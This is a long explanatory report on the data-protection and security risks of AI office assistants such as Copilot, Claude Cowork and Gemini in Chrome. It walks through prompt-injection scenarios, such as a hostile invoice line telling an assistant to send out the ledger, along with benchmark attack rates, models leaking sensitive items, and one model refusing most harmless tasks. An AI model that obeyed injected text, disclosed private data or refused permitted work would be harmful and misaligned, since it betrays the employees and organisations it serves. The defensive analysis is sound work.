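Such files were just as open before Copilot, but finding one could take hours, and few employees bothered. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, told John that companies built their permission systems assuming that this effort would deter curious employees. An assistant removes most of the effort by searching in seconds. Bargury also said that Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. He gave no count, and Zenity sells monitoring for agents, but anyone can test the mechanism by asking Copilot about salaries.

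Correcting the permissions takes time, but organisations can hide material from the assistant in the meantime. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends Restricted Content Discovery, which hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. Asböck's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) describes a comparable control for email. The setting, which is in preview and off by default, lets administrators stop Copilot from drawing on external or untrusted emails. It would protect the credit controller's messages, but it would also hide the suppliers' invoices that the clerk wants Copilot to find.

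### Labels and DLP rules

A sensitivity label's name alone does not keep an assistant out of a file. Before administrators promise the legal department that Copilot cannot read a "Highly Confidential" library, Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises them to check which usage rights the label grants and whether any DLP rule applies to Copilot. A label can encrypt a file and limit what its readers may do with it. Purview, Microsoft's data protection suite, treats Copilot as a location to which an administrator must direct a rule, much like a mailbox or a SharePoint site.

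The rule excludes anything with a chosen label, such as Confidential, from Copilot's processing. Office365ITPros tested it with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content. This reply kept the content hidden but revealed that the email existed. Bertram warns that files an employee uploads with a prompt can still leak, as can citations and titles, and in Brenda's case the title alone would have revealed enough.

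Microsoft has extended these rules piece by piece, and each extension shows where the earlier gap was:

- In 2025 the rules began to cover labelled emails, but only those sent on or after 1 January 2025, according to itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025).
- A later Microsoft notice, *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, covers files on a laptop's own disk as well as those in Microsoft's cloud. Office apps make this possible by passing the label directly to the service behind Copilot.
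- In October 2026 a label setting began to block every content-analysis feature in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, on supported versions, as reported in Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026).
- In November Information security and compliance's *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), a blog post, listed DLP for Copilot Cowork among the month's changes.
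- Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) expects a control for sensitive content that nobody has labelled to reach Cowork in January 2027.

An organisation that turns on a new Copilot feature therefore has to check whether its existing rules reach that feature yet.

Labels can also follow content out of the assistant. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, had Copilot turn a Highly Confidential conversation about an invented acquisition into a Word report, and the report had the same label. Since 1 July 2026, files that Copilot generates have inherited the highest label among their sources. But a balance that the assistant types into a ledger, or a sentence that it posts in a chat, has no file to carry the label. A screenshot of a contract captures the words but not the metadata in which software looks for the label.

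Google applies its own data loss prevention (DLP) rules in Chrome. Berschadski says Chrome Enterprise Premium, a paid edition, inspects the data that agents move and can block transfers of personal or financial data to public AI models. These rules cover what happens in Chrome, but the clerk's task also involves email, a ledger and a chat.

### The Copilot fault of January 2026

In January 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled Confidential, even though customers had set data loss prevention (DLP) rules to exclude emails with that label from Copilot. The exclusion failed in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders, including the inbox, do not appear to have been affected. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324, and its advisory attributed it to "a code issue".

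Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. The advisory that Office365ITPros quotes is dated 3 February. On 10 February Microsoft said that a fix was spreading across its servers, and it expected to complete the repair by its next update, on 24 February. Office365ITPros asked whether the fault had always been there or had come with a recent change. It also pointed out that confidential messages naturally end up in Sent Items, so that folder is easy to test before release.

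Sent Items also holds other people's messages, quoted in the employee's replies. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read entire threads there, including those quoted messages. If the clerk had answered the credit controller in a labelled email, the controller's side of the exchange would have been in the folder too.

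In a statement to the BBC, carried by GMX, Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see". It said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but that the behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience". Microsoft said it had updated the configuration for enterprise customers worldwide.

The first of these claims is probably true, although headlines about "exposed" emails suggested something worse. Copilot summarised a person's own sent mail and drafts for that person, and no colleague gained access to them. The content did not pass to a company outside Microsoft's contract for email, because that contract also covers Copilot.

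But customers had complained that Copilot did not follow their DLP rules. A DLP rule for Copilot only matters for content that the employee *may* see, because file permissions already keep Copilot away from the rest. An organisation writes such a rule when it is willing to let an employee read a confidential email but does not want an AI system to process it. It may worry that part of a summary will end up in a report whose author has not noticed where the text came from, or it may have promised a client to keep the client's papers away from AI tools. For that organisation the rule failed, even if nobody new saw the content. The policies "remained intact" only in the sense that the rules were still in the settings, since Copilot did not follow them in two folders for several weeks.

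The fault also exposed a risk that customers cannot remove by changing their settings. Microsoft writes the assistant, the labels and the software that enforces the rules, so a single mistake in its code can undo a customer's policy even if the customer changes nothing. In *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot* (Banerjee, 2026), a thread on Microsoft's forum, a customer asked how vulnerable this left its protections. A volunteer moderator answered that nothing can protect data from code changes, intentional or otherwise. That is a fair description of all cloud software, and a reason for an organisation to run its own version of the Project Bunny test in every folder and after every major update.

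### Work accounts and personal accounts

The account an employee uses determines which contract applies. If the clerk opens the same statement with Claude under a personal subscription, Anthropic's consumer terms apply to the screenshot, and the employer has no retention setting or administrator for that copy. Most of the other controls therefore work only if employees stay within the company's account.

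Anthropic recommends using a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. The assistant then can't reach the clerk's personal bank account, but it can still reach the accounts that the invoice task needs.

Cowork's desktop app offers a similar separation through its own browser, which starts without any of the employee's logins. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes an "Import cookies" button, which weakens this separation by copying login sessions from the employee's regular browser. The app lists banking, email and sign-in sites first and labels them, but every site is selected by default, so an employee who confirms without reading copies the sessions for all of them. An organisation can turn off the import, but any site the employee signs in to inside this browser remains available to Claude in later sessions on that computer.

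Keeping personal and work accounts separate also gives no protection when an assistant is connected to both. Shane Mac's agent, for example, posted his bank balance to his company's Slack.

### Network restrictions

An organisation can limit which addresses software on its machines may connect to. In Cowork, Claude writes and runs code, and administrators can restrict that code's outgoing connections to a list of approved domains. If the code tried to send the ledger to a server not on the list, the connection would fail. The restriction takes effect when a session starts, so tightening the list during an incident does not affect sessions already under way.

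The restriction to approved domains applies to only part of what Claude does. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, it doesn't cover web search, Claude in Chrome, web fetch (which retrieves the content of a page), or connectors built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connectors. An administrator who has approved three domains may believe that Claude can reach only those three, but Claude can still open a web form in Chrome and type the ledger's contents into it.

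The company's own firewall covers only some of the assistant's web access. Web fetch runs on Anthropic's servers, so its requests never cross the office network. Anthropic limits it to search results and addresses that the user has shared. Claude in Chrome's traffic looks like the clerk's own, so a firewall can block a site for everyone but has no simple way to block only the assistant.

An administrator has to use other controls to close these routes. Separate switches turn off web search and Claude in Chrome. Anthropic also provides lists of permitted and forbidden sites, which apply to both Claude in Chrome and Cowork's built-in browser. It recommends that organisations with sensitive data permit only approved tools. The list of permitted sites is probably the most useful network control for the clerk's employer, which could permit only the two supplier portals and the accounting system.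 The list still does not restrict what Claude writes on a permitted site. If Claude used the browser to reach the chat where the clerk posts the summary, that chat would have to be on the list, and a message there can contain anything Claude has read. This matters most when hostile text in a page steers the assistant.

### When permitted reads add up to a disclosure

All these boundaries apply to an item or a connection, such as a file or a website. In a 2004 paper, Helen Nissenbaum instead defined privacy by how information flows. In her account, *contextual integrity*, the setting that information comes from has norms for how it should move, and a flow that violates those norms is a breach of privacy. Five things describe a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, meaning the terms on which it is passed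 on, such as confidentiality between doctor and patient. A change in any of these can make an acceptable flow improper.

Suppose one of November's invoices is from a staffing agency, for twelve weeks' cover for the warehouse supervisor "during medical leave". The invoice doesn't name the supervisor, but the staff directory, which everyone in the company may read, lists only one warehouse supervisor. The clerk asks the assistant to explain in the team chat why agency costs have risen. The assistant reads both documents, then names the supervisor in the chat and says they are on medical leave for twelve weeks.

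The clerk was authorised to read both the invoice and the directory, and neither needed a label. The message contains no card number or other pattern that a typical DLP rule would catch, and the chat is an approved service. Yet the accounts department received the health information to justify a payment, and the assistant passed it to colleagues who did not need it. Most clerks would have made the same inference but kept it to themselves. File permissions cannot enforce that discretion, because they control who can read a file, and the breach happens when the assistant writes the message.

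In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models show such discretion in office tasks. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built 125 simulated tasks in which an assistant gathers material from email, chats, calendars and meetings and then sends something to a recipient. The recipient might be a manager, a subordinate, a peer, someone in another department or an outsider. Each task included four items that the recipient needed and four whose disclosure would violate privacy norms. A language model simulated the office software, and a model also judged which items each final message disclosed.

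All nine models that they tested disclosed sensitive items. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Tasks in which it disclosed at least one sensitive item | Share of the needed items it delivered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had a low rate of violations partly because it left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. Across the nine models, those that included more of the needed information also tended to leak more, though the correlation was moderate (about 0.4). Messages to superiors leaked more than messages to subordinates. Messages to outsiders generally leaked less than internal ones, which suggests that the models were better at respecting the boundary around the company than the boundaries inside it, where the finance chat is.

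These figures don't measure the failure rates of the assistants on sale in December 2026, because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and none came from Anthropic or Google. The documents were also synthetic. Human annotators agreed with the labels of "needed" and "sensitive" in 82.5% to 95% of cases, so some apparent violations are matters of opinion. The test is also easier than the warehouse example in one respect, because each sensitive item was included as something the assistant should leave out, whereas the supervisor's name and medical leave became sensitive only in combination.

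Fu and colleagues told GPT-5 to consider, before it acted, the roles of the sender and recipient and whether each item was appropriate for those roles. Violations fell from 27.8% to 22.1% of tasks, but so did the share of needed items it delivered, from 93.0% to 84.9%. More reasoning time helped only slightly. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger models did the job better but also leaked more. When the instructions listed relevant sources for GPT-5 to consult, its violation rate nearly doubled.

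GPT-5 also committed violations in more of the tasks, and delivered a smaller share of what the recipient needed, as the researchers raised the number of needed and sensitive items from one of each to twelve of each. This is a reason to give the assistant access to the folder of invoices but not the staff directory, even though the clerk may read both.

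## What happens when something the assistant reads tells it what to do?

Suppose one of the November invoices contains a line that a person would overlook, telling any AI system that opens the file to send a copy of the ledger to an outside address. The clerk never agreed to that, but the assistant reads the line while doing the clerk's task and may treat it as part of the job. This is *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker has no contact with the assistant and only leaves text where the assistant will come across it. The attacker also does not have to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that the same email, sent to a thousand inboxes, can compromise every assistant that summarises it.

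### One stream of text

Databases once had a similar weakness. Text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command, until programmers began to send the command and the visitor's text separately. Language models have no equivalent separation. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that at each turn, software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned into a single string. Markers show where each part begins, but the model reads them as more input. Training makes the model more likely to follow the user than a web page, though the right wording can sometimes overcome this preference.

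Office documents are full of genuine instructions, so stripping out everything that looks like an instruction would not help. An invoice, for example, is a request to pay a certain sum into a certain account. A clerk processing one wants the assistant to use the sum, be wary of a new account number and ignore a request for the ledger, but the file's format does not distinguish these three.

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to content that strangers can write, and a way to send data out. An attacker who wants to steal data needs all three. The clerk's mailbox alone provides them, since it holds confidential messages, accepts mail from anyone and can send mail. A browser does too, because even the web address it requests can contain data. An assistant that can't send data out can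 still do damage, for instance by changing a supplier's bank details in the ledger.

Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on products in everyday use. EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could leak data without the user doing anything (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Early in 2026, University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in assistants. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the assistant read data from other sites, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). Such an attack could bypass the protection that has kept websites from reading one another's data since 1995. In July, four research teams compromised AI agents within ten days. The targets included Claude's Chrome extension and an agent's stored memory (Constantin, 2026, *AI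 agent security*). An instruction that reaches the memory can also affect later tasks.

### Defences that lower the odds

Vendors start with training. Google trains Gemini on known attacks and uses *spotlighting*, which marks outside text so that the model gives it less authority. Vendors also run classifiers, separate models that check for signs of attacks or dangerous actions. Anthropic's classifiers inspect what a tool returns before Claude acts on it, and in the approval mode called Auto mode, another classifier blocks actions that look dangerous. Chrome checks each page while Gemini plans its next step. These measures can make attacks rare, but they cannot guarantee protection because they depend on learned behaviour, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*.

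Chrome adds a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which Parker (2025) describes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. Suppose the planning model reads the hostile invoice and proposes emailing the ledger to a stranger. Before Chrome acts, the Critic compares a description of the action with the clerk's request. Emailing a stranger doesn't help reconcile invoices, so the Critic should veto it. The planning model then gets feedback and tries another plan, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the clerk.

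The Critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not the page, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. This also limits what it can catch. If the invoice leads the planning model to enter a false total in the ledger, the Critic can miss the error because the action still matches the clerk's request to enter a total.

Chrome also restricts the sites the assistant may use for a task. In Parker's design, a gating function that has no access to page content sorts these sites into two sets. Gemini may read content from *read-only* sites, and may also click and type on *read-writable* ones. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, such as an unrelated advertisement embedded in a supplier's portal. A fixed rule restricts web addresses the model writes to known public ones, because an invented address could leak data. The version Parker described in December 2025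 was simpler and tracked only the read-writable set. In August 2026 Berschadski still listed the Critic and the site limits among Chrome's main protections.

For the invoice task, the permitted sites would be the webmail, the two portals, the accounting system and the team chat, so a hostile instruction could not send the assistant to the clerk's bank. The webmail is harder to protect because searching it takes typing and clicking. It would probably have to be read-writable, which means the assistant could also click Send. Chrome is also meant to ask the clerk before it sends a message.

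### CaMeL: planning before reading

Chrome's planning model still reads web pages, which in Parker's words leaves it "inherently vulnerable". CaMeL, a research design that partly inspired the Critic, keeps the planner away from outside content altogether. Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between a model that plans and a model that reads. The clerk's task would go like this:

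1. The planning model receives the clerk's request and a description of the tools, but no emails, invoices or web pages. It writes a short program that finds the invoices, extracts each total, fetches the statements, compares them, updates the ledger and posts a summary to the finance chat.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a total, the interpreter passes the invoice to the reading model. That model may fall for the hostile line, but it has no tools, and the program contains no step that emails the ledger.
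4. The interpreter keeps a record, for every value, of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call it checks those records against a set of policies and allows or refuses the call.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains why the last step is necessary: separating the models may not stop an attacker from tampering with the data in a correctly chosen action. Suppose the program does email the supplier about any discrepancy, attaching the relevant ledger entries and taking the address from the invoice. The attacker could put their own address on the invoice and receive the entries. A policy can prevent this by refusing to send ledger data to an address that came from incoming mail.

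Even with CaMeL, a false total on the invoice can reach the ledger, since copying totals is the task. The false total can also determine which of the planned steps the program takes, such as whether it queries the supplier. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering*.

The original tests of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

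Later tests found greater drawbacks to CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which a coordinating agent hands parts of a job to specialised agents, and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately. On a different benchmark, of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because CaMeL had fixed the plan before the data arrived. If a supplier's statement mentions a credit note elsewhere on the portal, an ordinary assistant can fetch it, but CaMeL can only follow steps already written into its program.

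The attacks that still succeeded all happened at handovers between agents. The coordinating agent had put text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another agent, which then treated that text as its user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing such text through a separate channel that the second agent's planner never receives. No attack succeeded after that, but the change lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points.

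Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test, and only 1.5% of attacks worked on Fable 5, although Fable 5 also refused more than half of the harmless tasks when no attack was present. An employer using one of these models might prefer to go without CaMeL and keep the 13 points. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as immunity, because attackers who adapt have broken every frontier model tested in large contests.

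Planning first is even harder for an assistant that works by looking at a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write out all its loops and branches before it sees anything. A separate model then describes each screenshot, and the task aborts if a redundancy check detects an attack.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which lets the planner see some of what the tools return and restricts what that content may influence. Software gives every piece of data an *integrity* label, trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality* label that lists who may read it. Combined data takes the stricter label of each kind. If the clerk, the manager and the auditor may read the ledger, and the clerk, the auditor and the supplier may read the statement, then only the people on both lists may read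 a comparison of the two:

{clerk, manager, auditor} ∩ {clerk, auditor, supplier} = {clerk, auditor}

One policy then uses the labels to allow a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything that influenced the decision is labelled trusted. Another allows data to be sent only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers.

The first policy, applied strictly, would block every payment after the assistant had read a single outside email. FIDES avoids some of these blocks by storing the email separately and giving the planner a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool without reading the email. If the planner needs information from the email, a separate model without tools can read it and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker may be able to make that answer wrong, but can't fit an instruction into it.

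With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary assistant, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and none with them on. When there was no attack, the ordinary assistant completed 75% of office tasks and 98.8% of banking tasks, while FIDES with checks completed 59% and 52.5%. Costa and colleagues regard most failures as intended. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, such as scheduling a payment, and FIDES stops the payment because the file is untrusted. Invoices are files of this kind. An employer could label those from known suppliers as trusted, but anyone who broke into a supplier's mailbox would then be trusted too.

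The newest work applies the idea to assistants that write and run commands, as Claude Cowork does. Nobody can reliably predict what a command will do, so *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) tracks what each command reads while it runs. It holds back the command's file changes until they have been checked, and blocks unsafe network requests before they leave. None of 19 attack cases succeeded, even when the researchers gave the attacker full control of the model's output after the injection. On office-style tasks, FLOWSH requested about a sixth as many approvals per completed task as a permissive sandbox that had to request approval whenever it could not guarantee safety, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower.

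### What the published attack rates measure

The security firm Gray Swan runs contests in which people write injections against leading models, and turns the attacks that work on many models into a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's September 2026 system card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. It measures how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
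|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but with Anthropic's general misuse classifiers, which sometimes passed the work to an older model. Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in tasks where the model operated a screen, and the attack success rate in those tasks reached 4.1% after 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%.

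Anthropic leaves out any model that the contestants had targeted, so these attacks were not tailored to the models in the table, and a determined attacker would probably do better. The scores also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% when it came out. The September figure is 4.8%, after Anthropic added 670 newer attacks and nine scenarios and changed some of the test conditions.

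The Decoder reports Anthropic's results for Opus 5 as a browser assistant across 129 scenarios. No attack succeeded with Auto mode on. Without it, 3.7% succeeded, compared with 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5. An employer therefore has to know which safeguards its settings turn on, as well as which model it has bought.

OpenAI's rates come from its own test environments. In August, indirect attacks succeeded against the three GPT-5.6 models between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. TechRepublic adds that these rates are not the probability of a breach in real use. Cross reports that in October OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol's resistance to indirect injection at 97.13%, meaning about 2.9% of attacks succeeded, and its resistance to instructions that users type themselves at 99.99%.

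PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around longer office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including a Gemini 4 model. This suggests that low scores on other benchmarks should not reassure anyone too much, though PromptArmor sells AI risk services and so has an interest in finding successful attacks.

### Why a low rate matters at scale

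Assume that a hostile page succeeds 1% of the time. Anthropic once reported about that rate for its browser extension against an adaptive attacker, one that tries and combines techniques known to work, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a meaningful risk. If each exposure is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ. For 500 exposures:

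1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.007 = 99.3%

If each hostile page has a 1% chance of hijacking an assistant, the chance of at least one hijacking reaches 50% after 69 exposures. An employer with 500 staff reaches 500 exposures once each person's assistant has opened one such page. Even at a rate of 0.1%, the chance over 500 exposures is 39%. The calculation counts only hostile pages, and an employer rarely knows how many of those its assistants open.

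Real exposures are unlikely to be independent. If one email reaches 500 inboxes, the same model processes the same words with the same safeguards each time. In the extreme case, either every assistant follows the email's instructions or none does, so there is a 1% chance that all 500 mailboxes are compromised. The expected number of compromised mailboxes is still five, but a breach is less likely and much worse than if the exposures were independent.

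Test results also show that repeated attempts at an attack are not independent. VentureBeat reports that an attack on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt in a screen-operating test, and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the overall success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The attack probably works within a few attempts in some scenarios and almost never works in others, however often it is repeated.

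However, attackers can raise the risk by learning from failures, so their hundredth page may work better than their first. The 99.3% figure could therefore be too high or too low for a given employer.

Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat its check on incoming text and its check on outgoing actions independently. How much the second check helps depends on whether it catches attacks that the first one misses. Two checks that each missed one attack in 20 would together miss one in 400 if their failures were unrelated, but one in 20 if the same attacks fooled both.

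### Valid permissions, unauthorised purpose

When an injection succeeds, the employer's other systems may register nothing unusual. The mail service receives a valid token, the accounting system receives requests from the clerk's session, and the clerk has the right to open every file involved. Security specialists call such a program a *confused deputy*, because it has real authority and someone without authority has induced it to act. The permission checks correctly establish that the clerk is allowed to do this, but not that the clerk wanted it done. A data loss prevention rule might stop the ledger from being sent out, but is unlikely to block a new account number.

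Anthropic tells organisations that the risk of injection in Cowork is "non-zero". It advises users to avoid granting access to sensitive files and to limit browsing to trusted sources. This advice is as hard to reconcile with the clerk's job as Anthropic's warnings about Claude in Chrome.

The research firm Gartner has advised employers to block AI browsers outright. An employer that doesn't want to do that should therefore assume that some injection will eventually work, and limit in advance what it could achieve. For the invoices, one assistant could read the suppliers' emails and fill in a table, without being able to send anything or open the ledger. A second, which never sees the emails, could update the ledger from the table. The table should accept only amounts, dates and names from the existing supplier list, or the hostile line could reach the second assistant through it. A person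 would still handle changes to bank details, phoning the supplier on a number already on file. This arrangement is less convenient than having a single assistant do the whole job.

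## In whose name does the assistant act, and who answers for it?

A clerk asks the assistant to pay the reconciled invoices, and it pays €4,310 to the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names. The bank receives a valid order, and the accounting system records the payment under a name that depends on how the assistant signed in.

### Three ways to sign in

The assistant can use the clerk's session, hold a token that names both the clerk and itself, or have its own account.

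| Arrangement | What the accounting system sees | What the employer can revoke separately | When the clerk leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's session | The clerk | Nothing in the accounting system, because ending the session signs the clerk out too | Access ends with the clerk's account, but the clerk's logins on suppliers' portals may stay open |
| A token naming both | The clerk, with the assistant acting for them | The assistant's grant, while the clerk keeps working | Recurring tasks stop once someone ends the grant, though tokens already issued may work until they expire |
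| An account of its own | The assistant, and the clerk only if the software adds the name | The assistant's account, for everyone who uses it | The assistant keeps working, perhaps with nobody responsible for it |

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard for exchanging one token for another. In *impersonation*, one party receives another's rights and nobody can tell the two apart. In *delegation*, the party that acts keeps its own identity and openly represents someone else. An assistant in the clerk's session is impersonating the clerk. A browser agent's actions are nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's, according to South (2025) in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards.

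Impersonation also makes it harder for the employer to hold the clerk accountable. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards agency, warns that an agent running under a user's account undermines *non-repudiation*, the ability to prove who did something so that they cannot credibly deny it. After the money is sent, the clerk could falsely blame the assistant, or might be unable to prove that the assistant did send it.

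Giving the assistant its own account solves that problem but creates others. The account needs a credential, and the quickest one to set up is a long-lived access key. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, and NIST notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If several employees share the assistant, the accounting system also needs a way to identify who requested each payment. South found no popular protocol that supports agents working for a team whose members have different permissions.

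To close an agent's account properly, South recommends deleting the agent's identity in the company's central directory and passing the deletion on to every connected system, much as a company does for departing staff. If the company only cancels the password, the agent's registration and access rights may remain, and someone could reactivate them.

### Reading a token that names both

The employer's sign-in service could issue a token like this one for the invoice task. This example is simplified, and a real token would also carry a digital signature.

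```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "aud": "https://ledger.example",
  "sub": "clerk@employer.example",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant-07" },
  "client_id": "assistant-vendor-app",
  "scope": "invoices.read payments.draft",
  "exp": 1796120100
}
```

- `iss`, the issuer, is the employer's sign-in service. The accounting system uses the signature to check that this service really issued the token.
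- `aud`, the audience, is the accounting system. Any other service should refuse the token.
- `sub`, the subject, is the clerk, whose authority the assistant is using.
- `act`, the actor, is the particular assistant that is using it.
- `client_id` is the app that the vendor registered.
- `scope` lets the assistant read invoices and draft payments, but not release them.
- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:15 UTC on 1 December 2026.

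Many systems treat the `client_id` as enough to identify the assistant, but several agents can share one registration, so it doesn't show which of them acted (McGuinness, 2026). McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* would standardise how different kinds of token describe the actor, which currently varies between systems. It was an individual proposal to the internet's standards body, with an expiry date of 1 November 2026.

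The actor claim in this token lets the accounting system allow the clerk to change a supplier's bank details but refuse any assistant that tries to do so in the clerk's name. If the assistant used the clerk's session instead, the system could check only whether the clerk may make the change. The same is true if the system doesn't read the `act` claim, because it will then treat the assistant's request as the clerk's.

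The `act` claim also does not show what the clerk asked for. The standard limits it to information that identifies the actor, so the names are the same whether a payment goes to the right supplier or the wrong one.

### Why a cap on access is not enough

*Least privilege* is the principle that a person or program should have only the permissions its task requires. Google's principle for Chrome, which Berschadski set out, is weaker, because it only keeps the agent within its employee's access. One line shows the difference:

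what the task needs ⊆ what the assistant may do ⊆ what the employee may do

Google's principle only prevents an assistant from having more permissions than the employee it acts for. If a clerk has twelve permissions in the accounting system and the task needs three, an assistant with all twelve satisfies the principle. Least privilege would limit the assistant to the three it needs.

The cap is still worth having, particularly for an assistant with its own account, because a hurried administrator might otherwise give it access to everything. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes the same cap as a rule of thumb and recommends that permissions be narrow, limited in time and generally non-transferable.

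When people share an assistant, it becomes unclear whose permissions set the cap. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026), a governance professional in healthcare describes a colleague who is allowed to see patients' records and builds an agent that runs with that access. The colleague then shares the agent with someone who isn't allowed to see the records, and that person can now get them by asking the agent. The agent stays within the cap because it never exceeds its creator's permissions.

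One remedy is to check the permissions of whoever makes the request, as the payment agent Twin does. If the answer goes to a group, the permissions of everyone who will read it matter too. South advises matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will receive its output.

Limiting an assistant's access to what its task requires is harder because nobody knows every step in advance. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Invoice work is more regular than most office work, so an employer can list the two portals and the ledger functions the assistant needs, let it draft payments and have someone else release them.

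IMDA prefers limits that software enforces over instructions in a prompt. If the assistant should not change bank details, the employer should remove that function from the assistant's tools, since it may not follow an instruction to leave the function unused. IMDA also reports that MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, by default lets each agent built into another company's software act only within that vendor's products.

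### When one agent hands work to another

The clerk's assistant might hand the reading of invoices to a more specialised agent. That agent needs to read invoices but has no reason to draft payments, so its authority should shrink at the handover. Security specialists call this narrowing *attenuation*. In the invoice task it would look like this:

clerk (12 permissions) → assistant (read invoices, draft payments) → reader (read invoices)

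With token exchange, the assistant sends its token to the employer's sign-in service and requests a narrower one for the reader. The service can issue a new token with only `invoices.read` in its scope. The clerk remains the subject, the reader becomes the current actor, and the assistant moves one level down:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "invoice-reader-02",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant-07" }
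}
```

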